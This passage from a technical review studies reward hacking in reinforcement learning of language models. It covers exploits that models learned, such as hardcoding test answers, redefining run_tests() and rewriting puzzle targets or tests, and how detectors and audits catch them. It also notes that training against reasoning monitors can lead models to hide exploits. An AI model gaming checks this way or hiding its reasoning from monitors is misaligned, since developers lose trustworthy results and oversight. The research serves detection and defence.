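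Zhang examined all 2,821 accepted programs that failed the extra tests and judged 47.57% to be truly wrong. The 95% interval is wide, from 36.4% to 60.5%, because the errors cluster on certain tasks. In the other cases, the extra tests rejected correct code, used inputs the task does not allow, assumed a different convention, or hit a time limit. The figure was 68.84% in an earlier version of the review and fell as Zhang found more defects in the extra tests.

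The share of accepted programs that failed the extra tests barely changed during training, from 14.5% in the first quarter to 15.2% in the last, a difference well within the noise. It held steady even though, in 11.9% of the groups with at least one pass, every program rewarded for passing the original tests failed the extra ones.

Zhang found no signs of deliberate test-passing tricks in the programs. The 55 wrong programs with the most frequent recurring error were all different, so no single program was spreading. The untrained models already made most of the same mistakes. The reported counts imply about 16 rollouts per step, so a run visited each task only about three times, and training had little opportunity to reinforce a bug specific to one task.

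Longer training didn't change the result. Zhang trained two other small models for 800 steps, using three seeds each, and the share of groups in which every accepted program failed the extra tests did not rise in either model. Zhang would probably have detected a rise of about 3.4 points over the run in the DeepSeek model, but could easily have missed a rise of about four points in the Llama model.

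### Exploits that took over from a rare start

Wrong programs and exploits compete directly in a set of runs by Deng, Bie and Ponomareva (2026), in *SimHack*. They trained Qwen3 models with 0.6 and 4 billion parameters on medium and hard problems from LeetCode, a programming practice site. In one version, the prompt included a few example tests, and a program that passed those received full reward even if it failed the complete test suite. (The reward also included a small credit for code that compiles.)

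Among the programs that passed only the examples, ordinary wrong programs were relatively common and clear hardcoding was much rarer, but hardcoding still came to dominate training. On a grid-colouring problem, one response returned stored answers for three grid sizes and 0 for every other size. Copying the examples works on every problem, whereas the accepted errors in Zhang's runs shared no method that training could reinforce.

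In the other version, the loophole was in the test procedure. The prompt named the function that would evaluate the program, run_tests(), but did not show its code. If a model defined its own run_tests(), the verifier ran that version instead of the real tests, so a response could pass by defining a function that does nothing.

This exploit can spread from a very low starting rate. In runs with 256 rollouts per step, a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model used or attempted the exploit in only 0.09% of its responses before training, or about one response every four steps. In every run, responses that passed only by the exploit outnumbered correct ones within 80 to 100 steps. After 200 steps, the model passed only by the exploit in about 79% of its attempts on evaluation problems, so at most 21% of its programs were correct. In another 14% of attempts, it wrote a correct program but still defined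 its own test function. When the same model trained without the loophole, it used the exploit in almost none of its responses, so the reward caused the spread.

At one appearance every four steps, the exploit would occur only about 20 times in 80 steps if training did not make it more common. Those few appearances were enough because the exploit worked on every problem and the model could learn it from any one of them. Honest programming was also much less reliable on medium and hard problems. In the arithmetic runs, a phrase that started out more than 50 times as common as the exploit faded because the honest method soon worked nearly every time.

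### What earlier fine-tuning contributes

Not every model adopts an exploit that is available to it. *Countdown-Code* (Khalifa, Khan and colleagues, 2026) gave models a number puzzle in two program files. One file contains the numbers, a target and a blank for an expression that uses each number once to reach the target. The other contains the test that checks the answer. Given 3, 5, 8 and the target 37, a correct answer is 5 × 8 − 3. But the model may edit both files, so it can also pass the test by changing the target to 16 and submitting 3 + 5 + 8, or by rewriting the test to accept anything. The training reward depended on the test and on basic formatting. The researchers separately checked every expression against the original puzzle.

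The first GRPO runs used eight instruction-tuned models. Only two, Qwen2.5-3B and Qwen2.5-Coder-7B, learned to exploit the files. The other six got better at the puzzle.

Khalifa and colleagues then added a common preliminary step, fine-tuning on solutions written by a stronger model. They collected about 16,000 solutions from OpenAI's o4-mini and kept the 15,599 that passed the test, as a developer without access to the true answers would. About 1.2% of the solutions they kept, or fewer than 200, were exploits that o4-mini had produced on its own when it could not find an answer.

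After this fine-tuning, models that had previously resisted still used exploits in close to 0% of their responses. Reinforcement learning then led some of them to use exploits in most of their responses. The general version of Qwen2.5 with seven billion parameters used an exploit in 85% of its sampled responses, and in 96.3% when it always chose the most likely next token, so in that setting it solved at most 3.7% of the puzzles honestly.

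When the researchers removed the exploits from the fine-tuning data and repeated the same reinforcement learning, exploits stayed near zero and the model solved about 78% of the puzzles. Fewer than 200 examples were therefore enough to make the model almost completely stop doing the task instead of learning it. The examples also influenced which exploit the model used. The seven-billion-parameter model nearly always replaced the test, whereas the three-billion-parameter model that had discovered exploits on its own changed the target.

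The effect varied widely between models. The exploit rate stayed near zero in Llama 3.1 8B even after the contaminated fine-tuning, and below 20% in a smaller Llama model and Qwen3 4B. Khalifa and colleagues also fine-tuned three models with about three billion parameters on 2,000 examples each, of which 5%, 10% or 20% were exploits. In all three, the exploit rate took off earlier when the data contained more exploits. The Llama model's final rate was about 80% regardless of the share of exploits in the data. The two Qwen2.5 models ended at about 19% and 40% with 5% exploits, and between 45% and 52% with the higher shares.

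The habit also carried over to ordinary programming tasks outside the training set. On HumanEval, a standard set of short programming problems, Khalifa and colleagues showed the models some of the tests and counted how many of the passing programs were written to fit those tests. For the seven-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model, the share rose from 3% before any training to 38% after fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. For its programming version, the share rose from 4% to 41%. The models had learned to override the test on the puzzle, but on HumanEval they stored the visible answers instead. A language model judged which programs were written to fit the tests, and its agreement with human annotators was moderate to substantial, so these percentages are less certain than those for the puzzle.

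By contrast, exploits hardly spread in *Investigating reward hacking*, a study by the research organisation EleutherAI. The team built about 750 programming problems with 26 types of planted exploit, ranging from putting a particular string in a comment to tampering with the tests' inputs. The problem descriptions included hints that a model could use to work out the exploit. The team tried many variations of reinforcement learning on Qwen3 models, mainly those with 8 and 14 billion parameters. Unless the prompt told the models to look for exploits, they learned them very slowly or not at all. In one run, the gap between the weak verifier's reward and a secure verifier's reward grew about five times more slowly than the reward itself. Many of the apparent exploits in that gap were genuine attempts with bugs that the weak tests missed.

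EleutherAI suspects that Qwen3 models do not readily generalise from one exploit to another. To test this, the team fine-tuned several models on examples of 13 exploit types and tested them on the other 13. When prompted to find exploits, the 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 and OpenAI's 20-billion-parameter GPT-OSS each found about 35% of them. Without that prompt, GPT-OSS used exploits in about 25% of cases and Qwen3 in fewer than 5%.

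Yet Qwen3 with four billion parameters quickly learned to replace run_tests(). The training sets may explain part of the contrast. One simple trick passed on every LeetCode problem. The other set had 26 exploits spread over 750 problems, so each would work on fewer than 30 if they were evenly distributed. If a model treats each exploit as a separate trick, none appears often enough for training to reinforce it much. This remains a guess, because neither experiment varied the number of exploits while keeping everything else fixed.

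### How well the starting rate predicts the outcome

If several exploits are available, their starting rates and pass rates might show which one will spread first. Lyu, Zhao and Qin (2026), in *Which Loopholes Get Found?*, tested this with language models as verifiers. These judges compare a response with a reference answer, and some of them accept responses with no answer in them, such as a lone opening brace or the words "Thought process:". For each such pattern, the researchers calculated its exposure, the number of rewarded appearances to expect per training step:

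exposure = rollouts per step × share of rollouts with the pattern × share of those that the judge accepts

With 256 rollouts per step, a pattern that occurs in 2% of responses and passes the judge 60% of the time has an exposure of about 3.1. One that occurs in 1% and passes 90% of the time has an exposure of about 2.3. The first should therefore spread sooner, even though it passes less often.

Only 19 of 174,760 responses from the untrained model, a version of Qwen2.5 with 1.5 billion parameters, contained any of the study's 14 patterns. In three control runs without planted patterns, no pattern spread within 300 steps. The researchers therefore planted all 14 through fine-tuning, each in 0.3%, 1.2% or 4% of the examples, and varied which patterns got which percentage. They used seven judges and compared hard problems, which the untrained model solved in one or two of eight attempts, with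 easy ones, which it solved in five to seven.

A pattern spread in 12 of the 33 runs with planted patterns. In all 12, the first pattern to spread was the one with the highest exposure. It was also the pattern the judge accepted most often in six of those runs, and the pattern the model wrote most often in only two. Lyu and colleagues then planted just two patterns at a time, chosen so that the one with higher exposure was lower on one of exposure's two factors. The pattern with higher exposure spread first in all six of these runs.

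In several runs, a pattern that the judge accepted more often later replaced the one that had spread first. This fits the theorem of Barzdukas and colleagues, in which exposure determines which strategy leads early on, but once one exploit fills most of a group, only a strategy with a higher pass rate can gain on it, and only if the model still uses that strategy. When the researchers had the verifier reject the leading pattern by rule in two runs, another pattern took over, and the first takeoff came only 10 or 20 steps later.

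None of the patterns spread on the easy problems, even at exposures up to 9.4. The judges accepted about 20% of all responses on hard problems and 61% to 67% on easy ones, so GRPO gave an accepted exploit about 2.6 times as much weight on the hard problems. Exploits also had less competition on the hard problems. But the two sets of problems came partly from different sources, which may account for some of the difference.

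In the main runs, no pattern spread if its exposure was below 1.92. This value is not a general safety threshold, because in another experiment the trick of replacing run_tests() began with at most 0.23 rewarded appearances per step, about an eighth of that value, and took over in every run. The two experiments used different models, learning rates and tasks, all of which can affect how much a model learns from one appearance.

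Deng and colleagues also found, when they compared training runs, that a model that used an exploit more often before training did not always reach onset sooner. They defined onset as the first step at which at least half of the rollouts use the exploit. Onset also varied between repeated runs with identical settings. With the same starting model, more rollouts per problem could make onset earlier, presumably because a rare exploit then has more chances to appear. Training on easy problems first also made onset earlier. They suggest that this order concentrates the hard problems late in training, when correct programs are rare and compete less with the exploit.

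The researchers got better predictions from a simulation that also tracks how a reward on one problem changes behaviour on others. They fitted it to ten runs of the 0.6-billion-parameter model and used it to predict when the exploit would take over in the four-billion-parameter model under eight new training settings. Its estimates of the median onset were off by 11.3% on average, compared with 23.5% for estimates from five actual runs of each setting. The researchers also used the simulation to choose four orders for presenting the problems. In real training, the onset came 96.6% later on average with these orders than with four standard ones. The delay gives a developer more time to stop a run, but it doesn't remove the exploit.

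### When a rare exploit spreads

The experiments began at very different rates, and the rarest exploits were not always the ones that stayed rare:

| Exploit or accepted error | Rate before reinforcement learning | Outcome | Real performance afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns that fool a judge, not planted | About 0.01% of responses | Did not spread in 300 steps | Not reported |
| Replacing run_tests() | 0.09% of responses | About 79% of responses | At most 21% correct |
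| Editing the puzzle files, after contaminated fine-tuning | Close to 0% of responses | 85% to 96% of responses | At most 15% correct |
| "Let me verify" in arithmetic | 5.9% of responses | Faded | 89% correct |
| "Reason step by" in arithmetic | 12.8% of responses | Took over | 2% correct |
| Programs that fail the extra MBPP tests | About 15% of accepted programs | Share did not grow | Slightly better than before training |

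A high starting share is dangerous if the accepted errors have a common method. In a language-model experiment by Moya and colleagues, the hacked share rose from 56.2% to 97.8% under GRPO, and correctness fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. It is much harder to predict from a low starting share whether an exploit will spread. An exploit at 0.09% could take over because it passed on every problem and the model often failed to find genuine solutions. The phrase "let me verify" was far more common and also passed on every problem, but the model learned to do the sums before the phrase could spread. Bugs that get past one task's tests seem least likely to spread, since learning one does little to help on any other task.

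Most of these results come from models with fewer than ten billion parameters and from runs of 200 to 800 steps. An exploit can look harmless in a short run merely because it rarely appears. In one of Lyu and colleagues' control runs, only five of 76,800 responses contained any of the patterns. A run ten times as long would produce about 50 such responses even if the rate stayed the same. Larger models might also find exploits that the researchers' detectors do not cover.

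Planted loopholes probably make exploits look more successful than they would otherwise be, because many of these loopholes work every time and on every training task. The loopholes in a developer's own training environments may be narrower, but there may be many more of them, and nobody has a list. Deng and colleagues cite an August 2026 post by Anthropic for reports that reward hacks and loopholes had begun to appear faster than they could be filtered or fixed. Their citation gives no starting rates or measure of lost performance, so the claim cannot be compared directly with the small experiments.

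## Signals about the reasoning

Many of the exploits that took over in these runs were visible in the responses, but the reward used only the verifier's verdict. A process signal adds information about how the model produced a response, usually by scoring its written reasoning.

### How a score enters the update

A developer can score every step of the reasoning, score the reasoning as a whole, or accept an answer only if its reasoning meets some further condition.

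In *DeepSeekMath*, Shao and colleagues described a version of GRPO that scores each step. It normalises the step scores across the group, then gives each token the sum of the scores for its own step and all later ones. If the three steps of a response have normalised scores of −1, 0.5 and 1, their tokens get advantages of 0.5, 1.5 and 1. Credit can differ within a response, which an outcome-only reward doesn't allow. The bad opening step gets the least credit, but its advantage is still positive because good steps follow it.

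For a score on the whole reasoning, suppose that a group of 16 attempts at the list task contains one running-total program, one program with stored results, and 14 honest programs that fail the tests. A judge reads the reasoning and gives the running-total response 0.9, the stored-results response 0.2 and each failed response 0.6. The advantages then depend on how the developer combines these scores with the verifier's verdict:

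| Reward | Running total | Stored results | Each failed program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verdict only | 2.65 | 2.65 | −0.38 |
| Verdict plus score | 3.50 | 1.43 | −0.35 |
| Verdict times score | 3.78 | 0.60 | −0.31 |
| 1 for a pass with a score of at least 0.5, otherwise 0 | 3.87 | −0.26 | −0.26 |
| Score only | 2.45 | −3.15 | 0.05 |

Adding or multiplying makes the exploit more likely even though the judge gave it a very low score. A reward of 0.2 is well above the group average when 14 of the 16 rewards are zero. With multiplication, training discourages the exploit only when the group contains at least four running-total programs. The condition and the score alone both discourage it immediately, but with the score alone, nothing in the reward checks that the program works.

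The developer could also compute advantages as usual and then shrink those of suspicious responses. *STAR-GRPO* (Tian, Li and colleagues, 2026) shows why this only partly solves the problem. Suppose a lone pass in a group of 16 looks suspicious and gets a trust weight of 0.1. Its advantage shrinks from 3.87 to 0.39, but each of the 15 failures keeps its advantage of −0.26, so training still pushes the model away from the honest attempts because of a pass the developer mostly disbelieves. STAR-GRPO applies the trust weights before it compares the responses. If its equations have an exact solution, the suspicious pass's advantage is at most 0.1, and each failure's is at most about 0.007 in magnitude.

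### When a score adds information

The table assumes a judge that detects the exploit. If the judge gives both passing programs 0.9, their advantages are equal again under every rule. A process score separates the two programs only if its errors differ from the verifier's.

Suppose, as before, that the model writes a genuine solution in 0.6% of attempts and an exploit in 0.4%, so the hacked share is 40%. The developer then adds a condition that 90% of the genuine solutions and 30% of the exploits meet. Now 0.54% of attempts are accepted solutions and 0.12% are accepted exploits, and the hacked share falls to 18%. If 90% of the exploits also meet the condition, the share stays at 40% and the condition only removes a tenth of the passes.

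A judge that checks the program against the ten test lists will approve the stored results, just as the verifier does. A judge that considers whether the method would work on any list may reject them. Tian and colleagues prove a formal version of this point for systems that compare two scores of the same response and flag a large gap. If an exploit raises both scores by the same amount, the gap doesn't change, and no test based on the gap does better than flagging responses at random.

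The 30% is also likely to rise during training. In Rad and colleagues' experiments, random verifier errors mostly slowed learning, and a judge that approved exploits at random would have a similar effect. But a language model's mistakes usually have a pattern. For example, it might approve stored results whenever the reasoning describes them as a lookup table for speed. Training can then reinforce that description until nearly every exploit includes it.

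### Grading mathematics with rubrics

*DeepSeekMath* and similar work score steps with one general model. The Rubric Reward Model, from *Curing Miracle Steps in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, instead grades a whole solution against a marking scheme specific to that problem. Gemini 2.5 Pro wrote the schemes, each worth ten points. The criteria had to be concrete and fair to any valid method, and they targeted common flaws. A scheme might require the solver to show that a quantity is not zero before dividing by it. Gemini then graded sample solutions with these schemes, and the researchers trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict the grades.

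The trained grader was better at detecting flawed reasoning behind correct answers than a general step-scoring model or a Qwen3 model given a list of typical flaws. Its F1 score, which combines the share of flawed solutions a detector finds with the share of flagged solutions that are flawed, was 0.69, compared with about 0.38 for the step-scoring model and about 0.55 for the Qwen3 model. Still, 17.6% of the solutions it gave full marks were flawed.

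The researchers then trained the same four-billion-parameter base model twice, each time for 200 steps on about 9,000 problems. One run used only the rubric score as its reward, and the other gave 1 for a right final answer and 0 for a wrong one. Both used PPO, the older algorithm that GRPO simplifies, so the result does not come from group-relative training.

On the 30 problems of AIME 2024, verified pass@1024 was 26.7% after outcome-only training and 62.6% after rubric training, a difference of about 11 problems. Like CoT-Pass@K, this measure counts an attempt only if its answer is correct and a judge, here Gemini, accepts its reasoning. Ordinary pass@1024 was also higher after rubric training, at about 84% against 58%, so the rubric-trained model found more correct answers as well as reasoning better.

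Miracle steps, in which the right expression appears without a derivation, fell by 71%, from 175 cases to 50. Failures to check the conditions for an operation fell from 232 to 113. Errors that didn't affect the answer rose from 67 to 118, an increase the paper attributes to longer, more detailed working.

The 71% figure excludes every response that Gemini gave full marks under the rubric, because the rubric reward could not have corrected those. This is a reasonable way to study what the reward changed, but it leaves out the flaws that a model would learn to produce if it were gaming the rubric.

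Gemini wrote the rubrics, graded the training data for the reward model and judged the final results, so it might have favoured the rubric-trained model. A comparison with human annotators found no sign of this. Gemini wrongly rejected about 17% of the sound solutions from the rubric-trained model and 16% of those from the other model. It accepted very few flawed solutions from either.

The human verdicts also suggest a smaller improvement than the headline results do. Annotators found flaws in 33% of the rubric-trained model's right answers (153 of 457) and 38% of the outcome-trained model's (152 of 403). The researchers collected these verdicts to test the judge, and a harmless slip counts as much as a miracle step. Still, most of the change seems to be in the kind of flaw and in the number of problems with at least one sound solution. Verified pass@1024 can therefore rise sharply while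 the typical right answer becomes only slightly more reliable.

The paper doesn't compare the rubrics with direct grading by Gemini, which would have cost far more. Some or all of the benefit may therefore come from Gemini's mathematical knowledge rather than from the marking schemes.

### Reasoning that the answer does not depend on

A grader of written reasoning can judge whether an argument is valid, but the model may not have used that argument to find its answer. In the study of miracle steps, the researchers also made a model answer without any working and looked at its 64 most likely answers. These included the right answer for 83% of the problems with miracle steps and 63% of those with other flaws. Blind guessing probably doesn't explain this, because these were competition problems with many possible answers. The researchers suspect memorisation but acknowledge that the evidence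 is only correlational. If a model recalls an answer and then writes a valid derivation for it, a grader checking the derivation would not detect the recall.

Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026), in *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, measure whether the answer depends on the reasoning. They cut the reasoning off after each token and make the model answer at once. Let pₖ be the probability of the model's original answer after the first k tokens, and p_T the probability after all T tokens. The causal importance of reasoning (CIR) is

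CIR = (1/T) × Σₖ JS(pₖ, p_T)

where JS is the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which is zero when the two probabilities are equal and grows as they move apart. If a model has settled on option C before it writes a word, C has almost the same probability at every cut, and CIR is close to zero.

Their other measure, sufficiency of reasoning (SR), tests whether the text is explicit enough for another reader. They delete the answer from the reasoning and ask a separate model, GPT-4o-mini, to work it out from what remains, once with the question and once without it. SR is 1 if the two answers agree and 0 if they differ. The test is lenient because the reasoning can leave out steps and still point to one answer.

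The researchers trained a three-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model on 40 puzzle and reasoning tasks, rewarding only the answer. CIR fell on 19 tasks and SR on 17. At the end of training, CIR was below 0.1 on 18 tasks. Both measures rose reliably only where accuracy improved by more than 50 percentage points.

On many of these tasks, the model apparently didn't need to reason in writing. Yu and colleagues trained it again with a prompt that made it answer immediately. On tasks where the reasoning model had ended with low CIR and low SR, the model without reasoning did about as well, and was five points more accurate on average. On the other tasks, training with reasoning gave an 18-point advantage.

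They tested two remedies. For eight tasks on which both measures had been near zero, they first fine-tuned the model on reasoning written by OpenAI's o3-mini, without the final answers. After reinforcement learning, CIR was about 0.05 with no such examples and 0.4 with 64. SR rose from below 0.1 with no examples to about 0.65 with 64 and 0.75 with 512. Accuracy rose from about 30% to between 50% and 63% in the runs with more examples.

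The other remedy needs no expert reasoning. It adds SR or CIR to the reward for each rollout:

reward = outcome score + α × SR

or the same with CIR. With a weight of 1, both measures improved and accuracy stayed about the same. That weight is large: a wrong answer with SR of 1 earns as much as a right answer with SR of 0. A model could also raise SR cheaply by copying the question into its reasoning, so the researchers repeated the measurement after removing any paraphrase of the question. The improvement remained.

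Neither CIR nor SR specifically detects exploits. If a model lists the expected test results in its reasoning and then puts them in a program, both measures could be high, because the program depends on the reasoning and another reader could reconstruct it from there. A wrong argument that leads clearly to a wrong answer can also score well. The two rewards make written reasoning more useful as evidence, but a separate check is still needed to judge whether that reasoning shows a genuine solution, an exploit or a mistake.

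### Effort, gradients and activations

Some signals don't require judging the written steps. Wang, Joshi and colleagues (2025), in *Is It Thinking or Cheating?*, assume that an exploit usually takes less work than solving the task. Their method, TRACE, cuts the reasoning at several points, makes the model answer at each one, and records how often these early answers earn the reward. The score is the area under the curve of reward against the share of reasoning used. It is close to 1 if the model could earn the reward from the start, and close to 0 if it needed nearly all of its reasoning. TRACE flags a response if its score is higher than the average for the model before training.

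The researchers planted loopholes in mathematics and programming tasks. One loophole put the right answer to a mathematics problem in the prompt as a problem ID. Models learned to use the ID without mentioning it, and in one example the model made an error in its working that led to the leaked number. To label such responses, they replaced the ID with a wrong answer and checked whether the model still got the problem right.

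On a three-billion-parameter model trained with leaked answers, TRACE reached an F1 score of nearly 1.0 in mathematics, while a 72-billion-parameter model that read the reasoning levelled off at about 0.7. In programming, TRACE scored about 0.6 and a 32-billion-parameter reader scored below 0.1. TRACE also helped to find a loophole without a prior description of it. The researchers grouped responses by TRACE score and asked a language model how the groups differed, and it identified the problem IDs.

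Written reasoning is weakest as evidence for exploits that need hardly any reasoning. When the prompt gave the answer as a calculation instead of a number, the model had to work it out in writing, and the 72-billion-parameter reader could catch the exploit.

But genuine solutions can also take little effort. Yu and colleagues point out that CIR is similar to TRACE, and in their experiments CIR ended near zero on many tasks with no planted loophole, because the model could answer them directly. TRACE would probably flag many of those right answers. The same problem arises in the running example, because keeping a running total is a textbook method and a capable model could write that program with as little effort as it takes to store ten results. Wang, Joshi and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE doesn't suit tasks that a model can guess or solve without extended reasoning, and that long-winded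 reasoning on easy problems could inflate TRACE scores.

In *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026) detect exploits using each response's gradient, the direction in which training would change the model to make that response more likely. Their method, GRIFT, computes the gradient for a small set of added parameters in five layers, compresses it into a short list of numbers called the fingerprint, and sorts the fingerprints into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, then reads the 16 responses nearest the centre of each cluster and decides which cluster contains the exploits.

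The proof by Moya and colleagues implies that the gradients alone cannot show which kind of response is wrong. The expert learns this by reading the 32 responses.

GRIFT reached F1 scores of around 0.8 on programming tasks and on multiple-choice logic questions from a law school admission test, compared with about 0.6 for TRACE. A larger model that read the reasoning scored about 0.1 and 0.4, respectively. On the logic questions, the exploit was guessing, and GPT-5 produced the reference labels by judging the reasoning, so those scores measure agreement with GPT-5. GRIFT became less accurate once more than 90% of responses were exploits, because its clustering method tends to produce groups of similar size. For the same reason, it would presumably be poor at detecting an exploit that appears once in a thousand responses.

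The researchers did not use GRIFT as a reward. They stopped reinforcement learning before the exploit had taken over, sampled new responses, kept those with right answers, and used GRIFT to remove likely exploits. They then fine-tuned the model on what was left. The table gives the percentage of test problems that a three-billion-parameter model solved without the loophole in mathematics and programming, and its ordinary test accuracy on the logic questions:

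| Training | Mathematics | Programming | Logic questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning continues with the loophole | 5.7 | 16.2 | 44.3 |
| Reinforcement learning stops early | 30.5 | 19.6 | 45.6 |
| Then fine-tuning on randomly chosen right answers | 32.0 | 15.9 | 48.3 |
| Then fine-tuning on right answers chosen by TRACE | 35.0 | 15.4 | 50.4 |
| Then fine-tuning on right answers chosen by GRIFT | 37.1 | 23.3 | 53.5 |
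| Reinforcement learning without the loophole | 48.4 | 36.5 | Not applicable |

Most of the benefit in mathematics came from stopping early, which raised accuracy from 5.7% to 30.5%. Choosing responses with GRIFT added another 6.6 points, 5.1 more than choosing at random. In programming, GRIFT was the only filter that improved on the early checkpoint.

A model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while processing text, can also reveal an exploit, though they may show nothing that the output doesn't. In a small experiment, a half-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 model learned to copy a wrong but rewarded number from the prompt instead of doing arithmetic. A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on the activations, separated copied from honest answers almost perfectly, but so did comparing the answer with the number in the prompt. The probe did little better than chance before the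 model began to write, when a warning would have been most useful. When the reward also required several lines of working, the model learned honest arithmetic and the exploit never spread. The experiment covered only one tiny model and one task, and probes may be more useful for exploits that leave no obvious trace in the output.

### Gaming the process score

A process score used as a reward is another proxy for what the developer wants, and training will favour whatever raises it. The DeepSeek-R1 team avoided learned reward models in its reasoning training partly for this reason. It said such models are open to reward hacking in large-scale reinforcement learning, and that retraining them takes extra computing power and complicates the process. For scoring individual steps, the team also found it hard to define a step in general reasoning and to decide whether an intermediate step is correct.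 Automatic labels were not good enough, and human labels were too slow to collect at scale. The team did find step-scoring models useful for ranking finished responses and guiding a search.

In one study of medical questions, the rubric judge was too generous. Tian and colleagues trained a four-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with GRPO, using GPT-4o-mini and a rubric to score its answers. On test questions, this judge gave the trained model an average of 0.56, while an independent judge using the same rubric gave it 0.27. The first judge credited about a quarter of the criteria that the second did not. Some of this gap may reflect a stricter second judge, and the rubrics concerned medical answers, not steps of reasoning. STAR-GRPO gave less weight to answers that a third model scored much lower than the training judge did. This raised the independent score to 0.32 and slightly lowered the training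 judge's score, but more than three-quarters of the gap remained.

The Rubric Reward Model could have a similar weakness, since its grader stays fixed while the model it grades keeps changing. The paper rejects the possibility that the model games the grader by writing more, because longer responses were less likely to have verified reasoning (a correlation of −0.24). But that correlation isn't enough to rule it out, because harder problems lead to both longer responses and more errors. The relevant test is whether extra length raises the grade when the quality of the argument stays the same.

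Training against a monitor of the written reasoning can make that reasoning less informative, because a model can earn the reward either by giving up an exploit or by hiding it. Signals that ignore the wording may have the same problem. Wang, Joshi and colleagues expect that penalizing high TRACE scores would produce exploits that work only after the full reasoning, although they did not test this. A model could produce such an exploit by leaving a necessary detail until the end of its reasoning.

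These objections apply less to a score that never enters the reward. CoT-Pass@K, for instance, uses a reasoning judge only to measure a model, so training cannot adapt to that judge. GRIFT's filter lies in between, because it selects training data once instead of rewarding the model over hundreds of steps, but its mistakes can still matter. In mathematics, 12% of the responses that GRIFT selected failed when the researchers replaced the leaked answer with a wrong one. Khalifa and colleagues found that even when only 1.2% of the fine-tuning data were exploits, later reinforcement learning made exploits the usual response in some models. If a developer used the filter and then resumed reinforcement learning with the loophole still open, the exploit could well return.

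## Audits of accepted answers

An audit is a separate judgement of whether an accepted response really does the task, which the training record doesn't show. If the verifier accepts both A and B, a single audit showing that A is correct rules out every labelling in which A is an error.

A developer can audit accepted answers before or during training. Before training, the developer checks the verifier by looking for wrong answers among the responses it accepts, then repairs the tests or drops the task. During training, the developer checks responses that the current model has just written and can use the findings to change the update. The earlier audit takes less work because it is done only once per run, but it covers only what the untrained model tends to write.

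### Auditing the verifier before training

Zhang audited the original MBPP tests before using them as a reward. The untrained model wrote 16 programs for each task. A task's leakiness was the fraction of programs that failed the longer set of tests, counting only programs that passed the original tests. If eight programs pass the original tests and two of those fail the longer set, the leakiness is 25%. Nobody had to read the programs, because a computer ran both sets of tests.

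Leakiness was a good predictor of which tasks would later reward incorrect programs. Across 216 tasks, Zhang compared it with the share of rewarded programs that failed the extra tests during training. The Spearman correlation, which is 1 when two rankings agree perfectly, was 0.80. Controlling for difficulty lowered it only to 0.79, so difficulty does not explain the agreement. With two other models, the correlations were 0.81 and 0.70. On the 77 training tasks that the audit flagged, 45.9% of the rewarded programs failed the extra tests, compared with 2.1% on the other 173. Repairing the flagged tasks, fewer than a third of the total, would have removed most of the disagreement between the two sets of tests.

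These correlations concern the location of suspect programs, not the damage they do, which was small in these runs.

The audit is weakest on tasks that the untrained model rarely passes. For each of the three models, one task had a measured leakiness of zero, but more than half of its rewarded programs failed the extra tests during training. The untrained models had passed the original tests on these tasks only 1, 4 and 1 times out of 16. Zhang calculates that four passes with no errors are compatible with a true leakiness of up to 60%. Tasks like these also produce the lone passes that GRPO weights most heavily.

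An exploit that works on every task is easier to find, as long as someone looks at the whole training set together. Replacing run_tests() began at 0.09% of responses, so 16 attempts at one task would almost certainly miss it. With 16 attempts at each of 250 tasks, there are 4,000 programs, and an exploit at that rate would appear in 3.6 of them on average, with about a 97% chance of appearing at least once. It would barely affect any task's leakiness, so a reader would have to notice the method itself.

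### How many audits it takes

During training, a developer might audit accepted responses at random. If the hacked share is q, the chance that n audits include at least one accepted error is

1 − (1 − q)ⁿ

| Hacked share | Audits for a 95% chance of seeing at least one accepted error |
|---|---|
| 40% | 6 |
| 10% | 29 |
| 1% | 299 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 |

If about 300 audits find no errors, up to about 1% of accepted answers could still be hacked. A single error is weak evidence of hacking, because it might be an ordinary bug. Ten errors would be enough to notice that they share a method. If 1% of accepted answers are hacked, the developer needs about 1,570 audits for a 95% chance of seeing at least ten errors.

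Whether auditing is practical depends on how fast the exploit spreads. Suppose that a model writes correct programs in 20% of its responses and replaces run_tests() in 0.09%. The exploit then makes up about 0.45% of accepted responses, and a developer would need to audit about 670 of them for a 95% chance of seeing it. With 256 rollouts per step, about 51 pass, so the developer would have to check every accepted program for about 13 steps. In training runs with this loophole, the exploit overtook correct programs within 80 to 100 steps, which would leave time to act.

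If the exploit's rate stayed the same, finding it by checking a tenth of the accepted programs would take about 130 steps. In practice, fewer audits are needed as the exploit spreads. Once it makes up 10% of accepted responses, 29 audits are enough, which takes about six steps at one program in ten. Sparse audits can therefore catch a spreading exploit before it makes up most accepted responses, though later than full audits would.

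The formula assumes independent draws, but accepted errors in Zhang's data clustered on certain tasks. Auditing 300 programs from a few tasks would therefore reveal less than auditing one program from each of 300 tasks.

### Which passes to audit first

Random audits are equally likely to select any passing answer, but GRPO's update gives much more weight to the only pass in a group than to one pass among many. It therefore seems sensible to audit lone passes first. This is an inference from GRPO's weighting, and neither Moya and colleagues nor Zhang tested it.

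Lone passes are also more likely to be exploits if the exploit works on every task, because most lone passes come from hard tasks, where honest solutions are rare. Suppose the model uses such an exploit in 0.1% of its attempts at every task. On a hard task that it solves honestly in 1% of attempts, the exploit accounts for about 9% of accepted responses. On an easy task that it solves honestly half the time, the exploit accounts for only 0.2%. To have a 95% chance of seeing the exploit, an auditor would need to check 32 accepted responses from hard tasks like this one, or about 1,500 from the easy ones.

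Auditing whole groups would help too. In some groups in Zhang's runs, every accepted program failed the extra tests. Such a group can have several passes, which an audit of only lone passes would miss.

Auditing only lone passes would also fail as an exploit spread, since several copies would then appear in the same group. The developer can avoid this by auditing every lone pass and, for example, a random tenth of the other accepted responses. To estimate how common errors are, the developer then counts each error found in that tenth ten times, to represent those in the unaudited responses. Moya and colleagues prove that such weighting gives the right direction of correction on average, as long as every accepted response has a known, nonzero chance of being audited and the auditor makes no mistakes. They warn that small audit probabilities make the estimate noisy, because a single error can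 then dominate it.

### Turning audits into a correction

The simplest use of an audit is to change an error's reward from 1 to 0. Moya and colleagues instead propose projected audit correction, which changes the direction of the whole update. It has four steps:

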